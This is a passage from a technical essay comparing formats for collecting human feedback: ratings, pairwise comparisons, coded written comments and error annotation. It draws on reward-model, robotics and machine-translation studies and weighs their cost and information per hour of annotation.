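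Centaur also beat Llama on experiments that were absent from its training data, such as a familiar gambling task with three options instead of two (0.42 versus 0.62). On questions based on a law school admission test, its loss was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92. But if each question had five options, as they normally do in that test, spreading the probability evenly would give a loss of 1.61, so the improvement over Llama wouldn't mean that Centaur could predict these answers.

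Critics have mainly disputed whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, and would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, including data that people didn't produce. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's responses in economic games with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with only 35%. However, that result reflects what Centaur had learned from human data, and the same method might have fitted the artificial player equally well if the team had trained the model on that player's choices.

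Another reply, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argues that successful prediction isn't explanation, and that Centaur behaves wildly implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. The first objection matters little to a designer who only wants predictions, but the second matters more because a new response format also changes the experiment, and simulated people may not react to it as real people would.

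Centaur was also trained on about 400 times as many judgments as the slow-judgments project collected. Its success shows that the computing now costs little, but not that a few thousand answers are enough. Because Centaur predicts choices, it isn't evidence that models can predict what people will write.

### Coding comments into yes/no criteria

A designer who cares about the content of comments but not their wording can turn each comment into a list of criteria and record whether the item meets each one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLBFF* with HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 requests to a chatbot, each with two replies. More than 7,000 annotators took part, and up to three of them wrote a comment of 50 to 250 words on each reply.

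The team asked a language model, DeepSeek V3, to list the criteria that each comment applied. For each criterion, the model had to quote the supporting passage from the comment and mark whether the reply met the criterion (yes, no or partially). A comment that praises the code but complains that a changed line has no explanation might produce a "yes" for "follows the user's requirements" and a "no" for "includes inline comments". In early trials that didn't require quotations, the model often invented criteria.

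This produced about 1.2 million criteria, which the team filtered in four steps:

- They dropped the 2.2% whose quotation didn't roughly match any part of the comment.
- They dropped "helpfulness", which made up 4.5%, because every comment opened by stating how helpful the reply was.
- They dropped the 13.8% with a verdict of "partially", since one person's "partially" may mean 25% and another's 75%.
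- They kept a criterion only if each of the other people who commented on the reply had mentioned a similar one.

The last step removed by far the most criteria. To find similar criteria, the team compared their *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, and required a similarity above 0.8, where identical embeddings score 1. This let "correctness" match "accuracy of information". About 100,000 criteria remained, or 33,000 after merging those that made the same point about the same reply.

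Three volunteers then checked 126 criteria against the original comments. The majority agreed with the coding in 88.9% of cases, with a sampling margin of error of about 5 percentage points. If the other 11.1% were all reversed verdicts, and yes and no were equally common, a coded verdict would carry only about 0.5 bits of information about what the person meant, compared with 1 bit if the coding were always correct.

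The reward model gets a request, a reply and a criterion, and training teaches it to answer yes or no. Its score for the reply is

ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

This score is the log-odds that a reply meets the criterion, so unlike a Bradley-Terry score, it doesn't depend on comparing the reply with another. The team compared the model with a Bradley-Terry model trained on people's comparisons of the same replies. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test whether a reward model prefers correct replies. PrincipleBench, which the team built from annotators' answers to fixed yes/no questions, also tests qualities such as clarity and lack of repetition.

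| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, trained on comparisons | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes/no, trained only on overall helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 | – |
| Yes/no, trained on coded criteria | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Same model, tested with one fixed criterion | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Coded criteria, with written reasoning before the verdict | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

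The model trained on coded criteria did best, but part of its lead came from the team choosing a criterion for each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. For the reasoning questions in JudgeBench they chose "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with reasoning. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the lead over the Bradley-Terry model shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0 on JudgeBench and from 5.1 to 3.4 on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, the model trained on coded criteria then did no better than one trained on a single yes/no verdict about helpfulness, which needed no coding of comments.

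The other gains are also modest. The lead on PrincipleBench is about ten of its 487 pairs. Starting from a much smaller language model, the lead was 1.1 points on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The model was better at spotting correct replies when it wrote out its reasoning, but worse at judging other qualities. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness because their earlier training rewarded it.

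The team also used the reasoning version to train a chatbot, Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests where another language model judges the answers, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. The Bradley-Terry model didn't write out any reasoning, so the two models differed in more than their use of comments, and this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the comments.

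### What the coding throws away

The filters keep opinions that several people share and remove most of the rest. The surviving criteria average 1.27 per comment, so 100,000 of them come from about 79,000 comments. There were as many as 245,000 comments in total, so up to two-thirds of them contributed nothing. If only one person noticed a factual error, the filters would have removed that criterion, although it may have been the most useful remark about the reply. A designer who wants to predict individual opinions needs the data that the filters discard.

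Loosening the filter by lowering the similarity threshold to 0.7 nearly tripled the data to 95,000 examples, but the scores fell slightly, to 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench. Raising the threshold to 0.9 left 11,000 examples and also lowered both scores. Both benchmarks mainly reward agreement about correctness, so they may not show any benefit from keeping unusual opinions.

The coding also doesn't record where the fault is, so the reward model learns that a reply is inaccurate but not which sentence made it so. The supporting quotation comes from the comment, not the reply, and the team used it only to check the coding. A designer could record the location by asking people to highlight the faulty passage.

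The list also doesn't show what people thought about criteria they didn't mention. Someone who comments on accuracy may leave out clarity because the reply was clear, because clarity didn't matter for that request, or because they ran out of time. Treating every missing criterion as "yes" would mix these cases together. A designer can avoid this problem by running a pilot to find out which criteria people use, then asking everyone about the most common ones directly.

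### Comparisons on criteria that people name

People can also name the criteria themselves and give a separate answer for each, so no language model has to interpret their comments. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this format to train robots. An annotator watches two videos of a robot attempting the same task, names aspects on which to compare them, such as speed or hygiene, and picks the better attempt on each. Choosing one attempt overall can be hard. For example, a robot putting toast on a plate may touch the toast with its gripper in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in the other.

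One reward model learns from all the answers. It takes the video and the name of the criterion k, and gives a score r(video | k). Its loss for a pair of videos is the Bradley-Terry loss, added up over the criteria:

−Σ ln σ( r(better video on k | k) − r(worse video on k | k) )

Because the criterion is given as text, a pretrained model can treat "fast" and "speed" as nearly the same. The team then trained the robot to imitate recorded attempts, with each attempt's scores on a selected list of criteria as input. At test time, they set those input scores high.

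For the toast task, annotators compared 295 pairs of videos and gave about 1,480 answers, or five per pair. They used 41 names for criteria, which the team sorted into six topics. As a control, the team trained other robots on a single overall preference per pair, with many more pairs so that the number of answers was close to that in the new format. Another method imitated demonstrations and successful attempts, without preferences. The table shows success rates from 20 attempts per task and method.

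| Task | Several named criteria | One overall preference | Imitation of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in the requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favours the new format by design. The robot has to put the cube in whichever of three bowls the user asks for, and a model with only one score for overall quality cannot represent that request. Without this task, the averages are 73% and 39%, still a large difference.

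Most of this evidence is about asking for several comparisons instead of one, not about free text. According to the paper's appendix, the team fixed the criteria in advance for every real task except the toast one, though other passages describe the criteria for folding shorts as the annotators' own. The toast task is therefore the clearest test of letting people choose their own words. Its success rate was 70%, compared with 10% using a single preference. However, each method had only 20 attempts, the standard error on the 70% was 10 points, and there was no version with fixed criteria to compare against.

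The format saved time because annotators watched each pair of videos once and answered several questions about it. Torne and colleagues found it about 1.85 times as fast per answer. At that rate, the 1,492 overall preferences for the toast task took nearly twice as long to collect as the answers on named criteria. But five answers about the same two videos are not independent evidence, since faster attempts may usually be smoother too.

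The benefit also depends on how the model uses the answers. In simulated tests, when the team averaged the scores for all criteria into one number and trained the robot with a different method, it placed two objects in the right boxes only 18% of the time, compared with 84% for the full method. Using a single overall preference gave 79%, and the difference between the formats on this task was within the margin of error.

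A list that people can extend also changes as the items improve. When the robot was learning to fold shorts, annotators first commented mostly on whether each fold happened. Once it folded reliably, they turned to wrinkles and alignment. This keeps the feedback relevant, but a designer who wants to compare early and late versions needs a few criteria that stay the same.

### Turning a comment into a number

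A designer can also reduce each comment to one score. The simplest method is to measure how similar its embedding is to that of a reference sentence, such as "This reply is excellent." This takes little compute but is crude, because comments about the same subject may have similar embeddings even if they disagree. For example, "the dates are right" and "the dates aren't right" share nearly all their words. Similarity is safer for grouping criteria by subject. Wang and colleagues used it this way and stored the yes/no verdicts separately.

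Designers also score predicted comments by their similarity to real ones, but this can reward vague predictions. If every comment starts by saying how helpful the reply was, a prediction that does the same will resemble all of them. Suppose predicted comments average 0.78 similarity to the real comments on the same items, and 0.75 to real comments on other items. Only the difference of 0.03 reflects anything specific to the item. Comparing predictions with real comments on randomly chosen items is therefore a useful check, much like comparing a model of ratings with a constant guess.

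A language model acting as a judge can do better, because it can read "aren't" and work out what the person meant. It might estimate from a comment how many stars the writer would give. But its errors add to the writer's own. If a person's rating correlates at 0.7 with their latent judgment, and the judge's estimate correlates at 0.8 with the rating but has errors unrelated to the writer's, the estimate correlates at 0.56 with the judgment. By the Gaussian formula, the estimate carries 0.27 bits about the judgment, compared with 0.49 for the rating itself.

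A rating estimated from a comment can be more informative than one given directly if people explain themselves more carefully than they choose stars. But the estimate can't contain more information about their judgment than the comment did, and it leaves out the reason and the location of the fault. If the designer only wants a number, it's usually easier to ask for one. Estimating ratings from text makes sense when the comments already exist without them, but the designer should still collect both comments and ratings from a few hundred people to see how well the estimates match the ratings people give.

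### Using comments to revise an output

A comment can also serve as an instruction. Someone points out a fault, a model rewrites the reply to fix it, and the designer trains on the new version. The model never has to predict the comment, so it doesn't have to learn how people word their comments, but it can still use details such as the location of an error.

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics and science problems. They started with a model based on Qwen2.5-7B that had already been trained on right-or-wrong scores but still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training problems. They gave it a critique of each failed attempt and asked it to try again. The critiques came from language models or fixed rules, so the results are only indirect evidence about what human comments could do.

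| Critique | Failed problems it then solved |
|---|---|
| "The generated solution is incorrect" | 7.1% |
| Same, with the correct final answer | 6.9% |
| Step-by-step evaluation of the attempt | 55.4% |

Giving the correct answer alone did not help, but explaining the errors helped a lot, as the theory of language feedback would suggest. Part of the gain may have come from the critic's skill at mathematics, since a critic that goes through a solution step by step may solve much of the problem itself.

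Zhang and colleagues then built the revisions into training with a method called Critique-GRPO. When all the attempts at a problem fail, the model revises them using the critiques. It then trains on both its attempts and a selection of the revisions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Critique-GRPO averaged 47.1% accuracy across eight sets of test problems, compared with 42.7% for the best method that used only right-or-wrong scores. With critiques that consisted only of "incorrect", it averaged 44.6%.

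Much of that improvement depends on the training procedure. When the team added the components one at a time, training on a randomly chosen revision raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, choosing better revisions added 0.7, and giving more weight to the words in them that the model had considered unlikely added 3.1. That last gain still depends on the critiques, because the weighting needs revisions to work on, but a designer who only added comments to an existing procedure might see little benefit.

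The same experiments show that a model may learn poorly from reproducing the text of a critique. Training the original model to write the critiques raised its accuracy from 32.0% to 34.8%, and training it on correct revisions raised it to 35.2%. The gap between the two methods was much larger with a stronger starting model, Qwen3-8B, where writing critiques raised accuracy from 53.2% to 54.2% and training on revisions raised it to 59.5%.

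Mathematics may be an easy case for this approach, because a program can check whether a revision reached the right answer. Human comments may also add little there, since Qwen3-8B did almost as well when it critiqued its own work (68.1%) as it did with critiques from another model (68.3%). Human comments are more likely to be worth collecting in matters of taste, such as whether a letter of condolence sounds sincere. But such a letter has no answer key, and a revision can follow a comment exactly and still make the letter worse. The designer therefore has to ask someone, ideally the person who wrote the comment, to judge whether each revision is better.

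## Comparing answer formats on the same items and the same budget

A written answer is usually more informative than a rating, but it takes longer to give. To choose between formats, a designer needs to know which produces the best model for the same time or money.

### What 100 hours buy

Suppose a rating takes 20 seconds, a comparison 40 and a written answer 180, including reading time. A budget of 100 hours is 360,000 seconds.

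| Format | Answers in 100 hours | Usable information an answer needs to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 18,000 | – |
| Comparison | 9,000 | 2 times that of a rating |
| Written answer | 2,000 | 9 times that of a rating |

If the designer only wants to know whether replies are acceptable, written answers may be unable to match ratings on the same budget. A written answer would have to give nine times as much information as a rating. No answer can give more than 1 bit about a yes/no target, so this is impossible if a rating gives more than 0.11 bits. Written answers are more likely to match ratings when the target is more detailed, such as which sentence of a reply is wrong.

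The factor of nine applies when every answer is about a new item. If the designer has only 2,000 items, the budget buys either one written answer or nine ratings for each, and the nine ratings partly repeat each other. Suppose each rating correlates at 0.7 with a judgment that all raters share, and the ratings' errors are independent. By the Gaussian formula, one rating carries 0.49 bits and the average of nine carries 1.63. A written answer therefore matches the nine ratings if it carries 3.4 times the information of a single rating.

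Written answers also take more work after people submit them. Suppose someone needs 20 hours to write and test instructions for coding the answers, then 30 seconds to check and code each one. The remaining 80 hours are enough for 1,371 answers at 210 seconds each, which raises the break-even factor from 9 to 13. With a budget of 1,000 hours, the factor is 10.7 because the fixed 20 hours are a smaller share of the total.

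People can also answer in several formats while they have an item in mind. Suppose reading a reply takes 15 seconds, rating it takes 5, and choosing between two replies takes 10. Reading two replies, rating both and choosing one then takes 50 seconds, so 100 hours yield 14,400 ratings and 7,200 comparisons. Collecting only ratings would yield 18,000, so adding the comparisons reduces the number of ratings by a fifth. This is worthwhile only if the comparisons don't mostly repeat what the ratings show.

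### Setting up the test

A pilot can measure how long each format takes, but the usable information depends on the people, the items and the model, so the designer has to train models and compare them. At the speeds above, a trial with 10 hours for each format would produce 1,800 ratings, 900 comparisons and 200 written answers. The measured time should include instructions, skipped items and answers that are later discarded.

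The items for each format should come at random from the same pool. Ideally, each person works in every format, in random order and with different items in each, because someone who had already read a reply to rate it would write about it faster. If switching between formats would confuse people, the designer can assign each person to one format at random, but this takes more people because some are more careful than others.

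The final measure must not favour one of the formats. A test on new ratings, for example, would favour a model trained on ratings. It might be better to test the models against what people later do, or against the careful judgments of a separate group. If neither is available, the designer can test every model on both new ratings and new comparisons and see whether the same training format gives the best results on both.

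Each format also needs a model that suits it and about the same amount of tuning. Training on a quarter, half and all of the answers shows whether a lagging format catches up as answers are added, which matters if the main collection will be much larger than the trial.

Small differences may be due to chance. If two models disagree on 10% of 1,000 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.1/1,000), or one percentage point, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. This standard error doesn't account for chance in which people took part. If five people wrote all 200 answers, one poor writer could spoil a fifth of them.

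### Ratings, preferences and reasons for the same replies

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared three formats on the same chatbot replies. Annotators saw a request and two replies and rated each reply on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said which reply was slightly better, better or much better, and explained why in writing. They couldn't call the replies equal, but they could say that neither was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

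The team trained reward models from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 tasks in four categories. In each task, the model picks the better of two replies. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| What the model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
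| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Same, starting from the model trained on helpfulness ratings | 93.7 |
| Verdict alone, which the model gives as text | 90.0 |
| Written justification followed by the verdict | 88.1 |

Ratings and comparisons did about equally well when the loss accounted for strength of preference. But the margin loss, which also uses strength, scored only 91.5, so a designer who tried only that loss would have concluded that ratings were better.

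Asking for more detail didn't improve the overall RewardBench score. Ratings of five qualities did slightly worse than ratings of helpfulness alone, even though Wang and colleagues chose the weights of the five qualities to maximise that score. Justifications lowered the score by 1.9 points compared with the verdict alone, so by this measure they wouldn't have been worth using for this model even if people had written them for free.

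The justifications don't account for all of the 3.4-point gap between 88.1 and the plain comparison model's 91.5. The model trained only on verdicts had the same kind of information as the plain comparison model but scored 1.5 points lower. It had to read both replies and name the better one, whereas the comparison model scored each reply separately.

The loss from the justifications also varied by category. On mathematics and coding, the model that wrote justifications scored 84.9, while the one that gave only verdicts scored 90.9. On hard general conversations, the model that wrote justifications scored higher, 82.2 to 80.0. Wang and colleagues consider this category the closest to what their annotators judged, so justifications may help with the kind of replies that people explained and do harm elsewhere. They also warn that their justifications were few and free-form, and that more structured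 ones might work better. The later RLBFF project got useful results from written feedback after coding it into yes/no criteria.

### Whether the comparisons added anything

The preferences mostly matched the ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings. But when two replies had the same helpfulness rating, people still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons capture finer distinctions than ratings do.

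Some of that consistency could have arisen by chance. The team based each pair's overall preference on the three most similar answers. If annotators saw no difference between two replies and picked one as "slightly better" at random, three annotators would all pick the same one 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always would. Annotators also had instructions to prefer the shorter reply if two were otherwise tied, which would produce agreement without any difference in quality.

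The training results are better evidence that the comparisons contained information the ratings lacked. When the team trained the rating model further on comparisons, its score rose from 93.0 to 93.7. When they converted the ratings into comparisons and trained on those, the score was 92.9. The difference was larger when they used the data to train a chatbot with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges a chatbot's answers against a reference model's, the original chatbot scored 38.1. Training on real comparisons raised this to 40.4, and training on converted ratings lowered it to 32.6.

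### What HelpSteer2-Preference leaves open

The experiment used the same replies for every format but not the same budget. Wang and colleagues don't report how long each kind of answer took. The amounts of data also differed, because the ratings covered about 10,000 requests with two replies each, while filtering reduced the comparisons to 6,766 training pairs.

The team dropped 10% of pairs because even the three most similar answers were far apart, and another 22% because the average preference rounded to zero. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, largely because the filtering removed the answers that disagreed. The filtering did help the reward model. Keeping the widely spread pairs lowered its score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using everyone's answers instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3.

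The smaller differences in the table may be noise. When the team retrained its 93.7 model without 42 requests that overlapped with RewardBench, the score fell to 93.3. Those were less than half a percent of the requests, yet the 0.4-point change is larger than the gap between helpfulness ratings and strength-weighted comparisons. The team also tried three learning rates for each reward model, tested several saved versions and reported the best RewardBench score, so luck may have raised some scores more than others. All the models started from the same language model, and a different one might have made better use of the justifications.

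The formats also differed in how much computing they needed. Training on an eight-processor machine took 24 hours for a rating model, 8 for a comparison model and 32 for a justification model. In use, the justification model may have to generate hundreds of tokens for each judgment, while the others need about as much computing as generating a single token.

### Timing the formats in translation

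Researchers who evaluate machine translation have timed several formats. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, studied three ways of judging a translated passage:

- a plain score from 0 to 100
- detailed error marking, in which people mark every error, classify it and say whether it is major or minor, and a formula deducts five points for each major error and one for each minor one
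- a hybrid called Error Span Annotation, in which people mark major and minor errors without classifying them and then give a score from 0 to 100

The team collected hybrid and detailed judgments of 13 English-to-German translations, 12 by machines and one by a person. Annotators' median times per passage averaged 34 seconds for the hybrid and 49 for detailed marking, a saving of 32%. Pooled across annotators, the medians were 29 and 38 seconds, a saving of 23%. The specialists who did the detailed marking also earned twice as much per hour, so detailed marking cost nearly three times as much per passage, based on the first pair of figures.

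The cheaper format ranked the translations as well as the other one. Both put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as an earlier round of detailed marking by other specialists. Plain scores from an earlier evaluation did worse, but they came from different people.

The number of errors marked depended heavily on who the annotators were. The specialists in the new study marked 0.53 errors per passage, while those in the earlier round had marked 3.37 in the same translations with the same method. Two groups using the hybrid marked 0.45 and 1.00 errors per passage. An experimenter who gives each format to different annotators could easily mistake differences like these for an effect of the format.

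Different annotators' scores correlated at 0.48 for the hybrid and 0.28 for detailed marking, although the two rounds of detailed marking also used different software. When people judged the same passages again two months later, their new scores correlated with their earlier ones at 0.40 for the hybrid and 0.19 for detailed marking. Rank correlation over time, however, was higher for detailed marking (0.21) than for the hybrid (0.15). People using the hybrid also agreed more with other annotators than with their own earlier scores, which is odd and suggests that these estimates are rough.

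The score at the end of the hybrid added information that the marked errors didn't contain. The scores people gave matched the earlier specialists' judgments of individual passages better than scores calculated from the errors the same people had marked, with rank correlations of 0.23 versus 0.17 in one group and 0.25 versus 0.24 in the other. Plain scores reached 0.21, slightly below the scores given in the hybrid. Kocmi and colleagues didn't time plain scoring, but they estimate that detailed marking can cost up to ten times as much per passage. If it does, the hybrid costs about three and a half times as much as a plain score, and the study doesn't show whether the improvement is worth the extra cost.

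Professional translators have since used the hybrid to judge nearly 50,000 outputs from the 2024 evaluation at WMT, an annual machine translation conference, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Having software mark the errors first may save little further time. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), revising automatic markings took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English, but only 2% less for English to German.

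### Showing translations side by side

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three people judge each translation in every format to avoid differences between groups. The table shows how well the raters agreed on which of two translations was better, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
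|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Only say which of two is better, and whether by a lot | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Song and colleagues estimate that choosing between translations without marking errors costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. The same money would buy about 1.5 times as many judgments, with at least as much agreement. But simple choices were worse at revealing subtle differences in quality, and they don't show what is wrong with a translation. People who see the same translation in three formats may remember it, which could make the formats look more alike than they are.

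Showing annotators two translations side by side made their error marking more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it in both translations 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together.

In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) measured how much time this arrangement saves. Professional translators used a version of the hybrid format to judge ten English-to-Japanese translations, viewing one to four at a time. Each translator worked in different arrangements but saw any given document in only one.

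| Translations on screen | Seconds per passage | Errors marked per passage | Seconds per error | Average gap between two people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 40.5 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 42.2 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 38.2 | 19.0 |

With three translations on the screen, 100 hours would yield about 6,700 judgments instead of 4,600. Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three because it was fastest and gave the closest agreement between annotators. But annotators marked a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time, and the time per error fell by only 13%. Some of the time saved may therefore come from overlooking errors or ignoring trivial ones.

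The improvement in agreement may also be smaller than it looks. The average gap between two people's scores shrank by 15%, but the gap between the best and worst systems shrank by about 17%, from 22.4 points to 18.7. The noise was about the same relative to the differences the scores are meant to measure. The main benefit of showing three translations is therefore that people make more judgments per hour.

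### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A designer can split the budget between formats. The best result in HelpSteer2-Preference came from training on ratings first and comparisons second, but that experiment didn't hold the budget fixed. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) held it fixed in simulations with SCoRa, a model that learns from both ratings and comparisons.

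SCoRa treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. Each real item a has a score θₐ, and the imaginary item has a score θ₀, which the model estimates from the data. The probabilities of a comparison answer r between items b and c, and of a rating t for item a, are

p(r) ∝ f(r) e^(r(θ_b − θ_c))

p(t) ∝ g(t) e^(t(θₐ − θ₀))

Here f describes how answers vary when two items have the same score, and g does the same for an item whose score equals θ₀. Changing f and g adapts the model to different answer formats. If the only answers are +1 and −1, and they are equally likely under f, the chance of choosing b is σ(2(θ_b − θ_c)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with scores on half the usual scale. If f is a normal distribution with variance 1, the answer is the difference between the scores plus normal noise.

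The model fits the scores by maximising the probability of all the answers, combined with a normal prior that keeps the scores from growing without limit. Fageot and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one best solution, and that raising a rating never lowers that item's score relative to θ₀. But θ₀ is the same for every rating, so the basic model doesn't correct for lenient and strict raters.

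A like/dislike rating separates the best items poorly, as does any yes/no question that nearly everyone answers the same way. An item 3 above θ₀ gets a "like" 99.75% of the time and an item 4 above gets one 99.97% of the time, a difference of about two answers in a thousand. If people compare these two items directly, 88% choose the better one.

In the simulations, a budget b pays for ratings at a cost of c_r each and comparisons at c_c each. If a fraction p of the budget goes to comparisons, it buys

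pb/c_c comparisons and (1 − p)b/c_r ratings

When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the simulated users judged items chosen at random from a set of 100, mixing the two formats didn't help. Ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even split recovered the true scores about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

Mixing ratings and comparisons worked best when Fageot and colleagues changed several conditions at once. In this setup, each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating. A few items were far better or worse than the rest, and mistakes about the best items counted much more than mistakes about the others. Ratings came first and identified the good items using less of the budget than comparisons would have. The program then used those ratings to choose mostly high-scoring items for the comparisons, which sorted them.

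Mixing ratings and comparisons helped most in a simulation where ratings were like/dislike, each comparison used as much of the budget as eight ratings, and information was available about which of five groups each item belonged to. With a budget equal to 100,000 ratings, the weighted correlation between estimated and true scores was about 0.6 for either format alone and over 0.9 for a mixture. Results were about equally good when anywhere from 10% to 90% of the budget went to comparisons, so the designer wouldn't need to find the exact split.

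That budget is too large for most projects. At 20 seconds per rating, it comes to 556 hours for 100 items, and an even split would collect 500 ratings of each item. Fageot and colleagues acknowledge that one user can't realistically give many independent ratings of the same item. Mixing had the largest advantage at high budgets, so a small project should expect less benefit from it.

Part of the gain came from starting with ratings, not only from choosing the comparisons carefully. In another simulation, where a comparison cost three times as much as a five-point rating, the team also tried using comparisons in the first stage. The best result came from starting with ratings and spending about half the budget on each format.

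A computer program generated all these answers using SCoRa's own equations. The simulated users never got tired, changed their standards or remembered earlier answers, and the time per answer was assumed rather than measured. Using the times from the 100-hour example, a designer could test the mixture on real people by spending 50 hours on 9,000 ratings and 50 on 4,500 comparisons of the highest-rated items, then comparing the result with 100 hours of ratings alone (18,000) and 100 hours of comparisons alone (9,000). If the designer cares equally about every item, the simulations give little reason to expect the mixture to do better.
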